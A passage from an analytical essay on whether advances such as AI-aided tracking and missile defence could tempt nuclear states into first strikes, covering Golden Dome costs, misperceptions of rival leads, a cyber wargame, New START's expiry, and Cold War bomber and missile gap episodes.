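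The first stage would mainly protect America's ability to retaliate. Interceptors in space would worry a rival more. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes them as satellites designed to ram missiles while their engines are still burning, and calls them the programme's most contentious element. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests, and flight tests begin in 2027. Defense One (2026) reported that Guetlein told Congress "we will not go into production" if the interceptors prove unaffordable.

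The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) put the cost of a system that met the president's order at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein's figure is $185 billion over ten years. He says outside estimators misunderstand the design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on it. Funding for even the cheaper version is uncertain. Trump asked for another $18 billion for 2027, but the Senate majority leader indicated in September that the money was unlikely to come. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reported Guetlein's warning that without more funding, the effort would probably end.

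The Congressional Budget Office concluded that a full Russian or Chinese attack could overwhelm even the $1.2 trillion Golden Dome system and that some missiles would hit their targets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The system needs 7,800 satellites to engage just ten ICBMs launched almost together, as reported in SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. It needs that many because satellites orbit the Earth, and only a few are close enough to a launch site at any moment.

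These numbers allow a rough test of Pimpale's argument about costs. The budget office's system would cost $448 billion without the space interceptors, so the interceptors account for about $750 billion, or $75 billion for each of the ten missiles. Stopping 20 missiles launched together from one area would take roughly twice as many satellites. If AI made everything ten times cheaper, the interceptors would still cost about $7.5 billion per missile, far more than a rival would need to build another one. The reversal of the cost advantage that Pimpale describes would require a much larger saving or a different kind of defence.

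The same system would be more useful to an attacker because, as Kent and Thaler pointed out, an attacker might face only the few missiles left after its first strike. A defence built to engage ten missiles could stop most or all of five, but would make little difference against 60. A weak defence is therefore most threatening to a country that already doubts its forces would survive a first strike.

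A country that cannot get missiles through an enemy's defenses has other ways to retaliate. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon suggests that a government facing a near-perfect shield might smuggle small nuclear bombs into the enemy's territory in advance, the way traffickers bring in drugs. That would restore deterrence but create new dangers, since a hidden bomb could be discovered, stolen or set off by mistake.

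### A plan that nobody can rehearse

Fearon makes a wider argument in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. He argues that some things would be impossible for any AI, even one far more capable than people. It could not break the laws of physics, or predict which of two plans a general would choose by tossing a coin in private. In his view, it also could not reliably estimate the chance that a disarming strike would work, because the strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, all happening once, against an enemy trying to prevent it.

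To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all of 100 launchers, an attacker can fail no more than about once in a thousand attempts. To be 95 percent confident of that failure rate from testing alone, it would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. Simulations can provide any number of trials, but they include only the countermeasures their designers thought of. Winter-Levy explains that cyberattacks are even harder to rehearse, because a test against the real command network might look like the start of the attack.

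Some parts of a disarming strike can be practised in peacetime. A navy that has followed every enemy submarine for months has evidence that it can find them, and test ranges reveal a good deal about a missile's accuracy. But the navy would not know whether its tracking would still work in a crisis, when the other side sends more submarines to sea, jams satellites and uses decoys it has kept in reserve. Fearon's objection therefore applies more strongly to a strike on an alerted enemy than to one on the kind of unalerted arsenal that Lieber and Press modelled.

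Slow adoption, which held Britain back on ironclads, could also delay an attacker, though only if its leaders wait for evidence that a new technology works. Horowitz notes that Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even after better rifles had proved effective. But he also warns that leaders who expect too much of new AI surveillance might take more risks in a crisis.

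### Where the two sides part

Fearon disagrees with Lieber and Press less than the titles of their works suggest. Fearon claims that a disarming strike is unlikely to succeed against "well-postured nuclear forces", which does not rule out success against neglected ones. Lieber and Press accept that states can deploy survivable nuclear forces even in the new era, but they expect the strongest countries to manage it and weaker countries with small arsenals to struggle. Both positions are consistent with the arithmetic, in which 20 launchers are far easier to eliminate than 100.

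They differ more over how much success an attacker would need. Many academics would consider a strike that destroyed 90 percent of Russia's weapons a failure, because the remaining 10 percent would devastate the United States. On this view, even a vulnerable arsenal deters. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes optimists who hold that such an arsenal has a large deterrent effect. American policy has long followed a different principle, damage limitation. Its supporters think that losing two cities is vastly better than losing 20, and that being able to reduce the damage makes American threats more believable.

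Engineering results cannot settle that dispute, because it concerns what leaders would tolerate. But the two standards apply to different decisions. A president considering a surprise attack in peacetime would compare losing two cities with losing none, while one convinced that the enemy was about to launch would compare losing two with losing 20. A partial disarming capability therefore adds little to the temptation to launch a preventive strike in peacetime, but could greatly increase the pressure to preempt in a crisis. Fearon also considers a crisis of mutual fear more dangerous than a premeditated attack.

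The other disagreement is about whether threatened states could adapt quickly enough. Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect them to respond to each advance in time, as they usually did in the Cold War. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues that nuclear weapons offer only temporary protection, and that a state without comparable AI would adapt too slowly. Pimpale agrees that a lagging state could expand its arsenal at first but would eventually pay more for each new weapon than the leader paid to neutralise it. He sees a treaty or interference with the leader's AI programme as the main alternatives.

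Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that very rapid progress in AI could leave an arsenal exposed until its owner adapted. The danger depends partly on whether rivals can see the advance. It takes years to put thousands of interceptors into orbit or fill an ocean with sensors, and rivals can watch it happen. But a sudden improvement in analysing data that a state already collects might leave no visible sign. A rival might then not know that its mobile launchers had become vulnerable, or might spend heavily to protect them from a breakthrough that never happened.

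## How states come to believe wrongly that a rival is ahead

A government can miss a rival's real breakthrough or prepare for one that never happened, and these mistakes carry different risks of a first strike. The risk depends on what each side believes about the other's technology, how soon it expects that technology to be usable, and what it thinks the other side believes.

### Four states of belief

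When one side really leads and both know it, they can at least bargain over the same facts. The weaker side can make concessions or protect its forces against a threat it understands. The main danger, as in Bas and Coe's model, is that the leader will want to use its advantage before it fades.

A hidden lead makes bargaining harder. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each 20. State A has secretly learned to track state B's missile launchers, which raises its chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent, so it expects 80 − 20 = 60 from a war. B still thinks the odds are even, so it expects A to settle for 50 and treats a demand for 65 as a bluff. If B knew about the tracking, it would expect to gain nothing from a war and would accept the remaining 35. But A cannot prove that it can track the launchers without showing B that they need better hiding places. A hidden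 lead can therefore push the state that has it towards war, while the other state stays calm and leaves its forces exposed.

The effect of an imagined lead depends on its timing. A state that thinks its rival will pull ahead next year has a motive for a preventive strike, but one that thinks its rival is already ahead usually has less reason to strike, because the shift it feared has happened and it would expect to lose a war. A belief that the rival will soon pull ahead is also harder to disprove, because a weapon still a year away may leave nothing for satellites to photograph.

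The remaining kind of mistake concerns what the rival believes. In the earlier example of A's new sensors, B attacked because it thought the sensors had made A much more willing to attack. B will expect an attack even if the sensors are useless and A knows it, as long as B thinks A trusts them. B may also expect an attack if it thinks A fears that B will disarm it and would rather strike first. Either belief gives B a motive to attack first, and B can be wrong about A's beliefs even if it has counted A's weapons correctly.

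### Acting on a warning that is probably false

Suppose A thinks there is a 5 percent chance that B will acquire a decisive technology within a year. In the earlier bargaining example, A would attack only if the chance was above 11 percent, so it waits. Then A's intelligence service warns that B is about to succeed. The service gives this warning in 80 percent of cases where B is about to succeed and in 20 percent of cases where B is not.

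In 1,000 such situations, B would really be about to succeed in 50, and the service would give a warning in 40 of them. It would also give a false warning in 190 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 230 warnings would be right, or 17 percent. In the notation of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(B is about to succeed | warning) = (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

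A now attacks, although there is an 83 percent chance that the warning is false. Its reasoning is sound, because it would lose much more by wrongly waiting than by wrongly attacking. If war cost each side 0.15 instead of 0.10, A would not attack on this warning, because the threshold for attacking would be a 28 percent chance that the warning is true, and the chance here is only 17 percent.

A second warning from an independent source would raise the chance to 46 percent. If the second source only repeated the first, the chance should stay at 17 percent, but leaders may not know where their reports come from. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) warn of this problem in estimates of Russia's arsenal in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*. Governments and private analysts cite one another's numbers, sometimes without the reader realising it, which can inflate the estimates.

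### Why estimates are too high

Military planners often prepare for the worst case. According to Kristensen and colleagues, most of the information in the public debate about Russian warhead numbers comes from the US military, which tends to favour high estimates. In 2020 US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, predicted a significant increase in Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons that had not happened by 2026. American agencies had for years estimated that Russia had between 1,000 and 2,000 of these weapons, so a planner who assumes 2,000 may be preparing for twice as many as exist.

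States can reasonably use a high estimate of a rival's capabilities when deciding how many shelters to build, because if the estimate is wrong, they have only built more than they needed. Using the same estimate to decide whether to attack is much more dangerous.

Overestimating a rival's force can also lead the rival to enlarge it. Suppose two states have 100 missiles each, and each overestimates the other's force by a quarter and builds enough to match its estimate. The first builds up to 125. The second estimates that force at 156 and builds up to that number, the first then builds up to 195, and the second to 244. An error of only a quarter in each estimate has led the second state to build a force almost two and a half times its original size.

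Institutions may have an interest in alarming reports. An air force that wants a new bomber gains from a frightening estimate of enemy defences, and an agency that missed the last surprise will not want to miss another. Such institutions can mislead a leader without lying. Suppose an agency has three analysts who work independently, each as reliable as the service in the example, and it warns the leader if any one of them is alarmed. The agency will give a warning 99 percent of the time when the danger is real, but also 49 percent of the time when it is not. After a warning, a leader who knew this would put the chance of a real danger at just under 10 percent and wait. A leader who thought the warning came from a single analyst would put the chance at 17 percent and attack.

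The rival may also want to mislead. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* says that a state may reveal a weapon to make competitors spend money on defences against something they only partly understand. But if the state exaggerates the weapon, a competitor may decide to attack before the weapon is ready instead of paying for a defence.

Concealment leads states both to overestimate and to underestimate their rivals. A secret weapon cannot deter a rival that does not know about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) discusses Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet device that would destroy the world fails to deter an attack because Soviet leaders have not yet announced it. But revealing a secret capability may help the rival defeat it.

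Many scholars concluded from this that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (winter 2019–20), Green and Long argue that this conclusion needs qualifying when rivals compete for many years without fighting. They expect a state to be more willing to reveal a capability if it could be duplicated and if the rival might not be able to counter it.

Suppose a secret way of tracking submarines would be worth 100 units to its owner in a war, and the chance of war is 5 percent. If the rival were certain to defeat the method after learning of it, the owner would lose 5 units on average by revealing it. If the rival had only a one-in-five chance of defeating it, the average loss would be 1 unit. A political benefit worth 3 units would justify revealing the method only in the second case.

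Both displays and silence are hard to interpret. A rival that shows off a weapon may be bluffing or may have a better one in reserve, while a rival that shows nothing may have nothing. If a rival would stay silent whether or not it had a secret weapon, its silence is no evidence either way, and a government that put the chance of such a weapon at 5 percent should keep its estimate there. A suspicious government may still treat the silence as a sign that the rival is hiding something.

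### From a false belief to a first strike

The argument that a false belief could cause a nuclear first strike has five premises, each open to objection.

1. The government overestimates its rival. But governments also make the opposite mistake. American intelligence expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years too late, which may have encouraged restraint.
2. The imagined lead threatens the government's ability to retaliate. Most leads would not, especially if the country has submarines that its rival cannot find.
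3. The government thinks the lead will soon be usable, or that the rival is about to attack. Timing is often the least certain part of an estimate, and uncertainty about it can be a reason to wait.
4. The government expects a first strike to succeed at a bearable cost. Against a nuclear rival, even a few surviving weapons could make the cost unbearable.
5. No alternative looks better than attacking. But a worried government can usually protect its forces for much less than the cost of a war.

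A government that is badly wrong about its rival's progress must know little about the rival's programme, but to expect a disarming strike to work, it must know almost exactly where the rival's weapons are. These conditions are hard to combine because the secrecy that creates the fear will often hide the targets too. Both are most likely to hold when the rival's forces are easy to see and the feared technology is not, as with missiles in silos and research on software.

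Formal models support the objection about timing. Most models of preventive war assume that states know how power will shift. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and they fight fewer wars than the usual models predict. In the earlier dispute over a province, A attacked because its chance of winning was certain to fall, so war was worth 720 to it and peace only 640. If there is only an even chance of that fall, peace is worth 784 on average, and A waits.

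*War Is in the Error Term* (1999) objects more broadly that any uncertainty used to explain war must also exist between states that do not fight. Nuclear rivals have often misjudged each other, but none has launched a first strike. A false belief may therefore contribute to a decision to attack, but it cannot be enough by itself.

### What a frightened government can do instead

Governments usually prefer to do something other than attack or wait, such as disperse their forces. Suppose that a government would lose 11 by attacking and 100 if its rival succeeded. After the warning in the example, its expected loss from waiting would be 17, so it would rather attack. But if dispersing its forces meant a loss of 3 and prevented three-quarters of the harm, its expected loss would be only about 7. It should disperse its forces whether or not it believes the warning.

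Building more weapons also provides insurance, though the rival may take it as evidence of aggressive plans. A state can put its forces on alert more quickly, moving submarines out of port and mobile launchers out of their garrisons to make a disarming strike harder. But the rival sees these movements and may think an attack is coming.

Letting lower-level commanders order a launch, or automating retaliation, reduces the pressure to strike first but raises the risk of a mistaken launch.

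Bargaining is especially difficult when the lead is imaginary, because the rival cannot offer to give up a secret programme it does not have. Searching a few sites would not prove that no programme exists. The rival can still offer inspectors wide access, but it may not want to reveal how weak it is.

### The Iraq war and the problem of unseen programmes

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Debs and Monteiro argue that most large and rapid shifts in power result from decisions to invest in weapons, whereas many models of preventive war treat a rival's rise as something outside its control, such as economic growth. If state A can see a weapons programme in time and would attack it, its rival B is deterred from starting one, and there is peace. If A might not see the programme, B may be tempted to finish the weapon in secret before A can act. Since A knows this, it may attack without conclusive evidence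 that a programme exists.

A simple game shows how often such an attack could be a mistake. Suppose B's weapon would do A 100 units of harm, and a preventive attack would leave A 20 units worse off whether or not B had a programme. If B never started one, A would never attack, so B could start one safely. If B always started one, A would always attack, and B would have wasted its money. The game is in equilibrium only when B has a programme 20 percent of the time. A is then indifferent between a certain loss of 20 and a 20 percent chance of losing 100, and it sometimes attacks. When it does, there is an 80 percent chance that B has no programme.

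The less A would lose by attacking, the larger the share of its attacks that are mistakes. If A lost only 10, B would have a programme just 10 percent of the time, and 90 percent of A's attacks would be mistakes. A state that loses little by attacking deters most secret programmes, but it will also attack on weaker evidence.

Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. The US government said that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and was trying to build nuclear weapons. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Friedman's *War and Chance*, a book about how officials judge probabilities, lists the overestimate of Iraq's programmes among the major errors of recent foreign policy. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, a government can rationally start such a war because it cannot rule out a weapons programme,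 and discovering one too late would be damaging.

The war is also hard to explain this way because inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. Even imperfect inspections should reduce suspicion when they find nothing. If inspectors would find a real programme only half the time, finding nothing would lower A's estimate from 17 percent to about 9 percent, below its threshold for attack.

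American leaders may have trusted the inspectors less than this, or expected to lose so little in the war that a small suspicion was enough to justify it. They may also have wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for other reasons. The case fits the theory, but we cannot use it to tell these explanations apart. It is also weak evidence about nuclear first strikes, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and the attackers used conventional weapons.

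### Hidden cyber advantages in a wargame

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame to test whether fear of a hidden lead would push people to strike first. The game was played by 580 people in 115 teams, at American military colleges and universities and in Norway, Thailand and Argentina, among other places. Each team acted as the cabinet of a country called Our State. Its neighbour, Other State, had equal military power, including nuclear weapons delivered from land, sea and air.

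In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in a border region and announced that it now ruled the region. In the second, it invaded Our State, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them preemptively. The researchers randomly gave each team an "exploit", a vulnerability, both or neither. The exploit was a secret way into Other State's nuclear command network that would probably stop that state from launching. Teams with the vulnerability learned from intelligence reports that Other State had the same kind of access to their own network. The two descriptions used almost identical language and expressed the same uncertainty about how long the effects would last.

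If fear of a hidden lead caused preemption, the teams with only a vulnerability should have been the likeliest to use nuclear weapons. None of them did. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and about 9 percent did in the second, all of which had the exploit:

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41 percent | 21 percent |
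| Exploit and vulnerability | 38 percent | 11 percent |
| Vulnerability only | 28 percent | None |
| Neither | 28 percent | None |

In the teams with a vulnerability and no exploit, 60 percent of players said after the first scenario that their vulnerability had made them more cautious about nuclear weapons, and 48 percent said so after the second. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. These responses support the view that a state usually has less reason to strike a rival it believes is already ahead.

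Confidence was more dangerous than fear. In the second scenario, 82 percent of the teams with only the exploit used it, as did 92 percent of those with both. Just over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway, imagining a lead they did not have. Of the 43 teams whose written plans for the second scenario described counterforce, 20 planned to use the exploit alone against Other State's nuclear forces, 19 planned to combine it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and only four planned counterforce without it.

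Some teams responded to the vulnerability by delegating authority to launch or by automating retaliation. One team told lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network. Under that order, a technical fault that looked like a cyberattack could start a nuclear war, even though nobody had decided to strike first.

At most about ten teams used nuclear weapons, so the difference between 21 and 11 percent may be due to chance. The teams also had no live opponent, and only about 16 percent of the players said they had technical or policy expertise in nuclear weapons. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be. It would work that well only against a highly centralised network with few backups. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a follow-up, argues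 that highly centralised networks can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation.

The vulnerable teams also faced a rival that already had its advantage. The game did not test how they would have reacted if they had believed a rival was about to gain one, which is the belief most likely to encourage a preventive strike. It also did not test a false report, though teams that believed a false report would presumably have behaved like those that believed a true one.

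### What satellites and inspectors can correct

Satellite images are good for correcting false beliefs about large objects, such as how many missile silos, bombers and submarines in port a rival has. Citizendium's *National technical means of verification* explains that they cannot show how many warheads are inside. In the earlier example of two countries with 100 missiles each, missiles carrying one warhead would look the same from orbit as missiles carrying three, but striking first would bring a large advantage only with three.

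For years, the United States and Russia corrected such errors through New START, a treaty that took effect in 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, the treaty also provided for 18 on-site inspections and two data exchanges a year, as well as notice of missile launches.

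This system broke down well before the treaty ended. The two countries suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, as the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* recounts, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. Russia then stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States did the same, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The last Russian figures, from September 2022, showed 1,549 deployed warheads on 540 missiles and bombers. The data exchanges had already stopped when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, but its expiry removed the legal framework for restarting them.

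Russia had offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, without inspections. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States did not formally respond before the treaty expired. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said a few days later that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. Neither side can now use the treaty's inspections to check whether the other is keeping to them.

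Intelligence has filled part of the gap. The US State Department had high confidence that Russia did not greatly exceed the limits in 2024, but thought it might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of the year. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 percent using the missiles and bombers it already has, but a large secret build-up would take time. Arming the bombers would take hours or days, adding warheads to the submarines could take months, and changing the land-based missiles could take several years.

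*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes an agreement in which countries would use satellites and other remote sensors, instead of on-site inspections, to check the number of fixed and mobile launchers and track heavy bombers. This could keep a country from wrongly believing that its rival has more launchers, but it would leave more doubt about warheads than inspections do. Neither remote sensing nor inspections would reveal secret access to a command network, or software that can pick out mobile launchers in satellite images.

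On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals or managing the risks. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has less reason to accept limits than the other two because it has just over 600 warheads and they have more than 5,000 each.

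## American beliefs that a rival was ahead, 1939 to 1983

At least four times between 1939 and 1983, American officials believed that a rival had taken the lead in a decisive weapon or soon would. Enough formerly secret papers from those years are now public to compare each fear with what the rival actually had, and to see whether the fear led anyone to plan an attack.

### The German bomb

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would use the discovery to make a bomb. They had little evidence beyond the excellence of Germany's physicists and its decision to stop selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt about the halt in sales in August 1939. In May 1942 James Conant, who helped to run the American bomb programme, thought the Germans might be as much as a year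 ahead.

In fact, German army officials had concluded early in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. German physicists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

Fear of a German lead helped to launch the Manhattan Project. It also led the Allies to attack the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water for its reactor research, first with saboteurs and then with bombers. The two sides were already at war, so the attacks did not start one. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had achieved. The Manhattan Project continued, giving the United States a real lead, and the first American nuclear test took place two months after Germany surrendered.

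### The bomber gap

At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, ten of the new Bison jet bombers flew past the crowd, turned around out of sight and came back with eight more. Observers thought they had seen 28 aircraft, and Western analysts projected a force of 800 by 1960. A year later an American U-2 spy plane photographed 30 Bisons at one airfield, and analysts multiplied that figure by the number of Soviet bomber bases. In November 1957 the intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 150 to 250 of the bombers by 1958 and more than 600 by the mid-1960s.

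The U-2 had photographed the entire fleet. Soviet factories built only 93 of the original Bisons, and most of these became tankers or patrol aircraft because they could not reach much of the United States and return. Later U-2 flights found neither the missing bombers nor factories that could build them. By May 1961, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 150 heavy bombers of all types, according to its *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

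The United States built almost 750 B-52 heavy bombers and more than 2,000 medium-range B-47s. The bomber-gap scare sped up B-52 production, but the Air Force had ordered most of the B-47s before the Soviet air show. Eisenhower, who had always doubted the gap, relied on the U-2 to find out whether it existed. Debates about preventive war had largely ended by then, and the scare did not revive them.

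### The missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, using a version of the ICBM it had successfully tested that August. The Soviets did lead in testing, but American officials wrongly concluded that this would soon become a large lead in missiles ready to fire. Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that Soviet missiles were coming off the assembly line like sausages.

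A month later Eisenhower received a secret report from the Gaither panel, a group of outside experts named after its first chairman. He had asked the panel mainly to compare ways of protecting civilians from nuclear attack, but it also examined the bomber force. The report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (printed by Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production in 1976), warned of a threat that "may become critical in 1959 or early 1960".

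The panel based part of its case on economic trends. It calculated that the Soviet Union was spending $57 billion a year on its armed forces and heavy industry, about as much as the United States. If Soviet military spending kept growing and American military spending stayed the same, the Soviet Union might be spending twice as much on its military as the United States within a decade. In its 1976 foreword, the congressional committee criticised such straight-line projections and complained that Americans had heard every year that the Soviet Union was about to overtake them.

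American agencies disagreed widely about how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have:

| Source and date of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, May 1961 | 50–100 | Up to 450 |
| Agencies' joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |

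Historians now estimate that the Soviet Union had about four intercontinental missiles in 1961. The Army and Navy, which made the lowest forecast in 1960, had predicted more than ten times that number. The Air Force, which wanted many more missiles of its own, had predicted fifty times that number.

The agencies were right that the Soviet Union could build an ICBM and wanted hundreds of them. They did not foresee that it would wait for a better model. The first model was so cumbersome that it could take up to 20 hours to prepare for launch. The agencies later judged that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and concentrate on its successors.

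Eisenhower adopted little of the Gaither panel's programme. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the National Security Council called for reports during 1958 on air defence, retaliatory forces and fallout shelters. Military spending rose slightly. President Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, later got money for many of the weapons the panel had wanted but not for a large shelter programme.

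The panel had a quicker effect on the alert status of American bombers. Its director, Robert Sprague, told WGBH that he had privately warned Eisenhower that the bombers could not retaliate if the only warning came after a Soviet attack had begun. He said that within a week a third of them were in the air around the clock. He was probably misremembering, since the Air Force aimed to keep a third of its bombers on the ground, ready to take off within 15 minutes, and did not reach that goal until 1960. He also recalled that within nine months at least 168 bombers could take off in time, which is more plausible.

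The same vulnerability led at least one commander to think about striking first. Sprague told the journalist Fred Kaplan that in 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who had commanded the bomber force for nine years, was not worried about a surprise attack. If LeMay saw the Soviets gathering their aircraft for an attack, he intended to destroy them before they took off. Sprague objected that this was not national policy, and LeMay replied that it was his own. This would have been preemption, and LeMay was relying on American spy flights for warning.

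In its timetable, the Gaither panel described the next two years or so as possibly the best time to negotiate from strength, because the American position might never be as good again. This is the usual reasoning behind a preventive strike, but the panel used it to argue for diplomacy and did not propose an attack.

### The gap reverses

Satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960 and could cover far more of it than the U-2 could. Kennedy's officials soon realised that the United States was well ahead. Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist who had joined the White House staff, recalled in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that "the missile gap had the other sign".

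The agencies set out the new evidence in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Besides the 10 to 25 ICBM launchers, they counted 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. The Soviet Union could devastate America's allies, but it still depended mainly on bombers and submarines to attack the United States.

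General Thomas Power, who now commanded the bomber force, did not believe the low count. He challenged it in a meeting with Kennedy on 20 September 1961, according to notes in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*. He said analysts had found 20 launch pads but had usable photographs of only 10 percent of the Soviet Union, so there might be many times more.

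The agencies had looked first where missiles were most likely to be, such as near the railways that carried them. They believed they had good coverage of more than half of those areas, so 20 known pads would suggest at most about 40. Power's figures would imply 200 if the pads were spread evenly. He had made much the same mistake as the analysts who multiplied the Bisons on one airfield by the number of bases.

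The United States continued its missile programme after correcting the estimate that had helped to justify it. McNamara asked for 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 36 submarines with 16 missiles each. Kaysen and the president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought 500 or 600 Minutemen and half to two-thirds of the submarines would be enough. According to Kaysen, McNamara also had to consider Kennedy's campaign statements and the Air Force's wish for perhaps as many as 10,000 missiles. Kennedy approved McNamara's figures.

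### Kaysen's plan for a smaller first strike

In June 1961 Khrushchev demanded a treaty by December that would change the status of West Berlin, a Western enclave inside East Germany. In August East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. If the Soviet Union cut off West Berlin, the United States planned to send ground forces and, if they failed, to carry out its general nuclear war plan, SIOP-62.

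Kaysen thought the leap from one to the other was absurd. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, his memorandum of 5 September 1961, he asked whether a president would really kill more than a third of the Soviet population because Soviet troops had repelled three American divisions. The plan also covered China and Eastern Europe, whatever their part in the war. An attack on that scale would give the Soviets warning and make retaliation inevitable. He proposed studying a surprise attack on only those forces that could reach the United States:

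| | SIOP-62, full force | Kaysen's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Points to hit | 1,077 | 62 at first, then 26 more |
| Aircraft and missiles | 2,258 | 55 bombers in the first wave |
| Soviet deaths | 54 percent of the population | 500,000 to 1 million from the first wave |
| American deaths | At least 16 million | 5 to 13 million if a few megatons hit cities |

The first wave in Kaysen's plan would hit 46 bomber bases and 16 points at ICBM sites. Another 26 bases, which Soviet bombers would use on their way to America, could be hit an hour later. Of the 62 initial points, 42 lay in pairs close enough for one bomber to hit both, so 21 bombers could cover those and another 20 could cover the rest. All 41 had to be over their targets within 15 minutes of one another. Kaysen assumed that a quarter of the bombers would break down or crash on the way, so he planned to send 55.

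The bombers would fly low and enter Soviet airspace at many points. American intelligence believed that Soviet air defences lost most of their effectiveness below about 1,000 feet. The United States would hold back most of its forces and tell Khrushchev that his cities were safe as long as he spared American ones.

Kaysen called the calculations "crude and sketchy", and they left little room for error. If each of the 62 attacks had a 95 percent chance of success and all were independent, the chance that every one succeeded would be 4 percent. At 99 percent each, it would be 54 percent. The allowance for lost aircraft was also small. If each of the 55 bombers had a 75 percent chance of arriving, the chance that at least 41 arrived would be about 60 percent, and even then some crews would have to take over missing crews' targets.

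Kaysen allowed for up to eight Soviet ICBM sites, but the Air Force could target only four of them at the time. In May the CIA had estimated that the Soviet Union had 21 submarines carrying 57 to 72 short-range ballistic missiles, and the first wave targeted none of them. The shorter-range missiles facing Europe would also survive the first wave. Kaysen suggested attacking them with aircraft based in Europe and on carriers, or deterring their use by threatening Soviet cities.

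Kaysen acknowledged the danger from even a few surviving Soviet weapons: "In thermonuclear warfare, people are easy to kill." He estimated that the full Soviet force could deliver between 1,000 and 2,000 megatons. One percent of that would be 10 to 20 megatons, and a few megatons on New York and Chicago could kill millions.

Kaysen's memorandum also warned about false alarms under the existing plan. If a false alarm sent the bombers towards the Soviet Union and the president then recalled them, they would need about eight hours on the ground before they could take off again, and American forces would be weaker during that time. Kaysen feared that commanders who had launched the bombers would therefore refuse to believe that the alarm was false.

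### How Kennedy received it

Kennedy saw a summary of the memorandum on 19 September. In *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19*, Taylor passed on questions for the president's meeting with Power the next day. One concern was that the existing plan was too rigid to allow a surprise first strike on Soviet military targets alone. Kennedy also wanted to know whether he could stop an attack once it had begun, and what would happen after a false alarm.

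At the meeting, Power told Kennedy that the danger of a Soviet surprise attack was greatest then and in the coming year. He advised that if a general nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first. The notes record no discussion of Kaysen's alternative. Kennedy asked how quickly the Soviets could launch their missiles.

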